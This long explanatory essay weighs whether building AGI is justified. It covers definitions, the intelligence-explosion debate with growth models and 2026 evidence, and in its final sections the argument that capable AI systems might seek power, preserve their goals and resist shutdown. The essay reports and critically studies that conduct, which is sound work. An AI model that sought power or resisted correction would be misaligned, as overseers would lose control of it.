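# Whether Building Artificial General Intelligence Is Justified: The Arguments and Their Premises

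## What the question asks and how the argument is put together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, and the computer scientist Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). For years AGI was mainly a subject of philosophical debate. Several of the largest technology companies now spend heavily to build it, and philosophers, economists, security analysts, legislators and the developers disagree about whether anyone should.

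As of December 2026 the builders include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which are all spending heavily on more capable systems, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, a group that tests AI models, adds Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to the companies that say they aim to build AGI. The objectors want different things. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks governments to block the development of both AGI and the still stronger systems known as superintelligence, while other campaigners have proposed banning only superintelligence. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues for a duty of caution but doesn't call for abandoning AI research. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think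 the term is too contested to serve as a goal at all. Some builders share the objectors' concern about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research needed to produce more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

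### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition ties AGI to the labour market, which gives people something to measure, but it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work such as bricklaying counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and infer that the company did not have physical work in mind. They also object that economic value leaves out abilities with no clear price, and that a system produces no economic value until someone deploys it.

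Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose their own scheme, which grades general systems by performance. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its grade depends on how it compares with people on most of them. "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a system at the top grade outperforms everyone. Above the Emerging grade, the comparison group is people who have the skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues don't set the share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and short of 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A system that can do the tasks counts even if it is never deployed.

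The strictest of the three definitions appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the report of a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. Here AGI must be commercially available. It must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. One profession that holds out is enough to withhold the label. (A footnote in the same report has a different wording, about beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which gives some idea of how unsettled the vocabulary is.)

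GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much these differ. After the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under a neutral set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. These scores are impressive, but none of the three definitions mentions solving puzzles of this kind.

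Astra is AGI of some grade on DeepMind's ladder almost by default, because Morris and colleagues had already classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI. It is less clear whether Astra has reached the Competent grade. Astra has not been shown to meet the charter's definition. The commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, found no public evidence that it outdoes people at most economically valuable work and settled on "proto-AGI". Morris and colleagues equate the charter's threshold with their Exceptional grade, which would put the bar higher still. Astra very probably doesn't qualify under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, since nobody has shown it beating top-decile professionals in every desk occupation. The institute's median expert, surveyed about four months before the launch, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system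 exists before 2100 and, if so, put the date at 2050.

So someone who says that AGI is already here and has done little harm may be talking about a different machine from someone who says that AGI would be a disaster. The working definition at the start, most cognitive work at the level of skilled people, is close to DeepMind's Competent grade. It suits the arguments below because widespread displacement of workers and automated AI research both become plausible around that level. It does not suit every purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, proposes dropping AGI as a threshold and watching for three abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. A system could have all three and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. Some of the worries about AGI may therefore become real before AGI exists.

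### Superintelligence, alignment and existential catastrophe

Superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpoge, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that machines still cannot drive in all conditions, a skill most seventeen-year-olds learn in twenty hours. Even if the proof holds up, Musk's conclusion doesn't follow, because superintelligence requires such ability across nearly all cognitive fields. Morris and colleagues, for example, class AlphaFold, which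 predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, as superhuman but narrow. LeCun's example is weaker than it looks, since driving is partly a physical skill and the definition concerns cognitive ones.

An AI system is aligned when its goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend, whether or not those intentions are good. A surveillance system that works as a secret police force intends is aligned. Loss of control is a separate concept, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that shape their future. Misaligned systems could cause it by undermining oversight, but people could also gradually give up oversight because the machines do the job better. METR counts both as loss of control.

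Aguirre thinks many of the dangers of AGI would remain even if alignment were completely solved. Klotz argues that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit a liability of general intelligence itself, which has let humans create threats to their own survival within about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs, by contrast, have lasted 450 million years without it. This comparison overstates the crabs' advantage because it sets a whole lineage against a single primate species, but Klotz's point about self-made threats does not depend on it.

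An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would not be existential in this sense if the survivors could rebuild. A catastrophe could also be existential without killing anyone. Aguirre accepts that a superintelligence might treat people well, but still objects that the future would belong to it. Two people with identical forecasts could disagree about whether comfortable, permanent dependence counts as a drastic loss, because the answer depends on their values.

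### Four senses of "justified"

One question is whether a particular company, with particular rivals, does wrong by building AGI. The answer depends partly on what would happen if the company stopped. OpenAI pledged in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and to start helping that project. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The pledge makes sense only if the rightness of building AGI depends on who else is building it and how carefully.

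Whether building AGI is prudent for people now alive is a separate question. It depends on whether they would take the gamble if they considered only their own interests, and not those of future generations. The answer differs from person to person, because a patient with a disease that faster research might cure has more to gain from haste than a healthy ten-year-old.

A state choosing a policy has options that no company has. It can fund, license, tax or prohibit AGI development, and it can negotiate with other states. Its choices therefore partly determine whether "someone will build it anyway" is true, whereas a company has to take that as given.

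Another standard is legitimacy towards those affected, which depends on whether the people who bear the risk have had a say. Good results do not make a decision legitimate, just as a successful operation does not excuse a surgeon who ignored the patient's refusal. Both sides say they accept this standard. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), writes that key decisions about AI need democratic processes and should not rest with AI laboratories alone. Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to decide. They disagree about what may go ahead in the meantime.

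"Whether" is a different question from "when" or "how" in all of these senses. Aguirre's position is closer to "not now" than to "never", despite his talk of closing gates. He accepts that people may one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once they have the science and the institutions to do it safely. Altman expects periods in which developers will have to solve serious safety problems before they go further. On paper, that leaves a dispute about timing and about who judges whether the problems are solved. On the question of "how", Morris and colleagues treat capability and autonomy as separate choices, so a laboratory could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant that responds when a person asks. These distinctions can mislead, though, because someone who would permit AGI only under conditions that no developer currently meets is in practice against building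 it.

### The case against

Critics rarely set out every step, and most of them lean on some steps more than others. Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI would lead to superintelligence. Once AI systems do AI research as well as people do, they can produce better systems, which do the research better still.
2. People might well lose control. Aguirre asks how anyone could control something they can neither understand nor predict.
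3. AGI would displace human labour, and to people's harm. Machines would replace workers across so many tasks that demand for human work fell, and with it wages, security or standing.
4. Military use would make war or oppression worse. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, has a motive to cut corners or strike first. A ruler with automated police needs the cooperation of fewer people.
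5. The benefits do not outweigh these harms, or do not need AGI. Aguirre's alternative is "tool AI", systems that may be very capable but never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.
6. Refusing is possible and would matter. Only a handful of firms make the specialised chips, so on Aguirre's account governments could verify and cap the computation that AGI would require.

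Therefore building AGI is not justified.

### The case for

1. AGI would bring great benefits. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* speaks of abundance, a faster-growing world economy and new scientific knowledge; METR mentions medicine, energy and education as fields that could use the extra intellectual labour.
2. The risk is manageable. Altman relies on releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt to each level of capability, alongside technical work on alignment and shared defences against, for example, engineered pathogens.
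3. It would be dangerous if a rival built AGI first, whether the rival is a careless company or a hostile state.
4. Abstaining is futile, because others would carry on.

Therefore building AGI is justified, at least for a developer or a state that takes enough care.

### Which premises each conclusion needs

A person can oppose AGI without accepting all six premises, because the harms are separate and add up. Within a single route to harm, the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 50% chance to AGI leading to superintelligence and a 20% chance to people losing control of it if it does. The risk from that route is then 10%, and more doubt about either step lowers it. Displacement and military harm do not depend on superintelligence, so this doubt would not affect them. Loss of control does not strictly depend on superintelligence either, since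 ordinary AGI systems that ran major companies, armies and ministries would already have power they could misuse.

The risk of losing control of AGI could by itself be a sufficient argument against building it. The loss might be permanent, would affect everyone, and would remove the means by which people normally repair their mistakes, so even a modest probability matters a great deal. The critic still has to show that the benefits do not outweigh this risk. To argue that a state should not build AGI, the critic must also show that the state's refusal would work. This may not be necessary for a developer, because on many moral views it is wrong to join in a grave wrong even when others will commit it regardless.

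Job displacement is a weaker reason to ban AGI. Governments have long dealt with lost jobs through taxes, transfers and labour law, and Altman says they may need new economic models to share the gains. A legislature could also permit AGI but restrict where it replaces people. Critics who want a ban because of displacement must therefore argue that no such remedy would work. One possible argument, which is more about political power than jobs, is that workers nobody needs would lose the leverage to win transfers.

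The premise that AGI would confer a decisive military advantage is awkward for both sides, because it gives critics a reason to fear the race and defenders a reason to win it. The two sides disagree about whether rival states could agree to stop and could check that the others had stopped.

In the case for building, the premises that the benefits are great and the risk is manageable could together show that building is prudent, without any appeal to rivals. A defender who gives up the claim that the risk is manageable must argue instead that a rival would be dangerous and that abstaining is futile, which supports only the weaker conclusion "better us than them". That conclusion is no objection to an agreement under which everyone stops. It also requires that a careful builder's entry improves safety by more than the resulting faster race reduces it. Restraint by one company could be futile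 even if restraint by governments acting together would succeed, so the fourth premise of the case for and the sixth of the case against can both be true.

The four premises in the case for building AGI do not establish that building it is legitimate. Even if AGI were beneficial, safe enough and certain to arrive, the people exposed to the remaining risk could still complain that nobody asked them.

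## Would artificial general intelligence lead to superintelligence?

The case against building AGI begins with the claim that machines would not stop at the human level. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), is the classic statement of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Yet his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

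Good starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so he doesn't explain how AGI would reach that level. He also doesn't say how much better each new machine would be than the one before. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving. However many generations follow, no machine will be more than about 21% better than the first.

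The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from a lower point and takes the argument in steps:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines at the human level.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI+, machines more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing prevents it. A war or a ban could be a defeater, so the argument can't show that superintelligence would arrive whatever people did.

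To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers assumes that engineers could extend the method that produced a human-level machine. This assumption is fairly modest, since there is no obvious reason why the method would stop working exactly at the human level. A method that worked purely by imitating people might stall there, though, because it would have nothing better to imitate. Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires a much stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the last, machines become about ten times better in 24 generations. How long that takes depends on how long each generation takes to build.

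After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, a technology ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. This is a fair complaint about the talk, but it may not damage the argument much, because Chalmers can replace "intelligence" with any ability that helps its owner design systems with more of it.

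### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that would have to follow for an intelligence explosion. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow, since intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

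Thorstad argues that a claim this strong starts out improbable and needs equally strong evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money as its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad doesn't think machine researchers would avoid this slowdown, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

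Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. AI research needs chips, factories and electricity as well as ideas, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest. Chips also have physical limits. The transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes a chip harder to cool.

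Thorstad's last objection is that adding computing power increases intelligence less than people assume. Exponential increases in computation have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

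Thorstad finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a small difference in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Bostrom's argument assumes that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He infers this from past progress by treating research effort as roughly constant, but sustaining Moore's law took increasing effort.

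These are good objections to Bostrom's timetable, but they do less damage to the claim that AGI would lead to superintelligence at all. Chip-makers kept improving their chips through more than forty years of steeply diminishing returns by adding researchers, and AGI might supply researchers in enormous numbers. Physical limits exist, but Thorstad gives no reason to place them near the human level. The chess evidence depends partly on the rating scale. Under the standard formula, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds.

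Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A system could be superintelligent without being as far beyond the best people as they are beyond mice, so someone can fear superintelligence without expecting AI++.

### A growth model of self-improvement

Economists have a way of making the disagreement more exact. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that when A doubles, developers need only half as much computation to reach the same capability. Let R be the amount of research going into better software. A simple model of progress is then:

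growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, the growth rate rises by less. The exponent β (beta) represents Thorstad's fishing-out problem by measuring how quickly further progress gets harder. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same amount of research can sustain.

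Human researchers have to become more numerous to keep progress going. If AI does the research, however, better software lets the same computers do more of it. Suppose that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. With β = 1, and a first doubling that takes one year, the model gives these results:

| λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
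|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years |

At λ = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. No real system could do this, so the model must stop being accurate before then. At λ = 0.8, progress keeps slowing and there is no explosion, yet software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in twenty years. This slower progress might still produce superintelligence, but it would give people more time to respond.

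Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without further growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They stress that full automation of AI research would not be enough to cause it. If λ is below β, progress would slow down even if machines did all the research, a possibility that Good's argument leaves out.

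The ratio of λ to β is hard to measure, but when software improves at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio at about 1, on the border. Small changes in the estimates could therefore move it to either side. Published figures for software progress at the frontier range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the initial stage of training and others cover the whole process. If research input still tripled each year, these figures would give ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) read the evidence as suggesting that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

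### What bottlenecks do to the model

The assumption that R rises in proportion to A is generous. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests require computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released product.

Suppose that researchers and experimental computing matter equally, so that research input rises with the square root of each. If the number of computers stays fixed, doubling A increases R by only 41%. Even with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling then takes about 1.3 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion. With these values, an explosion would require AI labour to account for more than five-sixths of the research input. If instead every researcher needs a fixed quantity of experiments to be of any use, additional AI researchers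 contribute nothing once the computers are busy, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Experiments require computing power, and training a new system from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson find possible ways around both constraints. For example, better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same computers could run more and more of them.

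This works only if experiments that use little computing power are informative. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models, about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, about 1.5-fold. A discovery may therefore be of little use until developers have enough computing power to exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better software eventually adds nothing unless computing power grows too. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that developers were expanding their computing power every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that would do well without that growth. Attempts to measure directly whether researchers can substitute for computing power in experiments have been inconclusive.

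The loop could also stall because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. If two processes each use half of the computation in training and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them, training becomes about twice as efficient and the gains stop there. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They also think that AI may get much better at improving AI, and at other tasks whose results are easy to check, while broader abilities lag. Progress could then accelerate without leading to superintelligence, which requires broad abilities. A lack of good data could hold back these broader abilities in particular.

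Money could loosen some of these limits, because developers earn more revenue from more capable AI and can use it to buy more chips. This feedback loop is slower than one that relies on software alone. It also depends on investors and on governments, which could deliberately slow it.

### The evidence from 2026

Fast progress in AI does not show that AI itself is driving the progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" for AI development, which compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into further development with how quickly progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1 if research is very productive for other reasons, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

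Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough estimate of the feedback. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. They acknowledge that the index has flaws, as does METR's measure of the length of task an AI can complete. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the ratio of λ to β is 1, those points would have to double research effort for progress to sustain itself, or roughly 15% more research effort per point.

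The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey that Anthropic reported in April 2026, staff estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. An increase from no productivity gain to a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. If this is right, AI is speeding up its own development, but not by enough to keep the acceleration going.

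These figures suggest that self-sustaining acceleration probably hadn't begun, but the margin of error is wide. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it comes from people judging their own productivity and because human labour is only part of what research requires. Technical workers in a METR survey put the benefit at between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold benefit would be only about 4% per point. But the threshold could also be too high. With the tenfold estimate of annual software progress and nothing else changed, it drops to about 7%, and the 9% figure would pass it. An average over the whole period also hides any recent increase, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

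AI does much more of the work of building AI than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their code by hand before 2023. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code by 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. The number of lines each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and an engineer with an AI assistant may simply write longer programs.

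OpenAI has reported similar changes. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. A company would be unlikely to spend this much on tools its researchers found useless. But these figures measure only what goes into research, so they don't show how much its output has increased.

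AI systems have had mixed results on tests of research ability. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Recent models generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra made four attempts to have AI carry out research on its own and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. An AI system with these strengths and weaknesses could speed up a laboratory's work considerably but could not yet run the laboratory.

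### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive result of the year was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. It was unverified when Alpöge announced it on 20 November 2026, but he had released it as about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Several independent checking programs gave the same result.

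Errors in the proof are therefore very unlikely, but nobody yet knows quite why it works. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote that no human understands it. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete human-readable account. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his own command of the mathematics.

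AI-assisted progress on the Riemann Hypothesis has been strikingly fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic had published a partial result and said it did not expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof. A proof arrived within about three months, which is evidence against the view that AI cannot produce deep and original work.

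The proof is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Lean can check a step in a proof without building anything, whereas someone with an idea for a better AI system may have to train a large model to test it. Cunningham and colleagues would expect mathematics to be one of the first fields where AI pulls ahead, because its results are easy to verify. The proof fits their picture of narrow acceleration very well, although AI may master other fields sooner than the people who work in them expect.

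### How soon

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. He has direct knowledge of the work, but his company also benefits when people believe such forecasts. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Both groups answered before most of the evidence described here existed.

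The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is for AGI in every desk occupation, which is much more demanding than an AI system building its successor. A system could build its successor well before 2050 and still be mediocre at legal work. A person could therefore accept both Clark's forecast and the institute's, and expect automated AI research two decades before AGI in the strict sense. That combination would be odd for anyone who believes in a broad intelligence explosion, which should close the gap within a few years.

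## Would people lose control of it?

Slow progress toward superintelligence would give people more time to learn how to control it, but they might still fail. They could lose control gradually through the economy, as they hand decisions to machines that make them more cheaply. Most of the debate among philosophers and AI researchers concerns a more hostile possibility, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have and keep it when people try to take it back. The argument for expecting this doesn't depend on the machines being malicious or conscious.

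### Why a capable system might seek power

In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding the means to an end, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the example of a system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to try to win or to relieve poverty instead.

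The thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a switch from the claim that a superintelligence could have hostile goals to the much stronger claim that it probably would. Carlsmith credits David Chalmers with a related point, that intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice. But the thesis does rule out the assumption that a clever enough machine is bound to work out what is right and then do it.

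A second idea explains why harmless-looking goals might lead to conflict. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as Bostrom did later, that very different goals call for many of the same means. Whether a system runs a port, looks for cures or trades shares, it can't continue after someone has switched it off or given it another job, and it will probably do better with more money, computers and information. People could therefore expect a capable system to have some reason to preserve itself, protect its goal and gather resources, even if they didn't know what the goal was. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it.

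J. Dmitri Gallow tests the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and asks which choices would then tend to be rational. Such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance. If it can have either A or B for certain, a coin toss between them is never better than both. It also leans towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave it more choices later. If one outcome lies behind the left door and two lie behind the right, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that it should go right.

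Gallow doesn't find a general lean towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. An agent with random desires might not lean towards self-preservation because being switched off, unlike choosing the door with a single outcome behind it, leaves many ways the world could go, and the agent might care about any of them. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence.

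Developers don't draw goals at random, though. They train systems to finish long tasks despite obstacles, which could favour systems that preserve their options and keep whatever they need. They also train systems to do what people ask. Gallow's result therefore rules out the simple argument that almost any goal would lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't settle which goals training produces.

Even the tendency of agents to preserve their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its ends, but not to keep those ends. Once an agent has dropped a goal, that goal is no longer one of its ends, so not pursuing it isn't a failure of instrumental rationality. One reply is that a system that plans ahead can foresee the change while it still has the goal,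 and has a reason to resist it then.

It is also unclear how strong an AI system's reason to seek power would be. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If extra money makes success one percentage point more likely, it isn't obvious how much reason a system has to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. An AI system might likewise want some power and stop well short of destroying anyone. The comparison is less reassuring when one side is much stronger, as in many cases in the history of empires.

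Müller and Cannon (2021) think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the full range of human abilities, which includes asking whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a fixed goal. If both claims concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks false, because a system that can reflect on its goals wouldn't keep just any goal. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the system to escape control. Müller and Cannon accept that a purely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage.

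They have found a real ambiguity, but it may not remove the danger. A tobacco executive can understand the case against cigarettes and still sell them, so being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up. And a system could be very hard to control without questioning its purposes, so long as it can plan, understands people and computers, and notices when someone is about to stop it. Carlsmith builds his argument on abilities like these and rarely uses the word "intelligence".

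### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns what he calls advanced, planning and strategically aware (APS) systems. These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, which includes a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do with power over people. An AGI might fall just short of this definition, since it need only match skilled people, while a less general system that excelled at hacking could meet it.

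Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column shows how the total would change if the premise in that row were certain and Carlsmith's other figures stayed the same.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
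| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

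The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though he didn't say in his note which premises' probabilities he had changed.

The total is a product, so it changes in proportion to each factor. If the probability that safe systems are much harder to build were 10% instead of 40%, the risk would fall by three-quarters, to 1.3%. When Carlsmith used his own low and high figures, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

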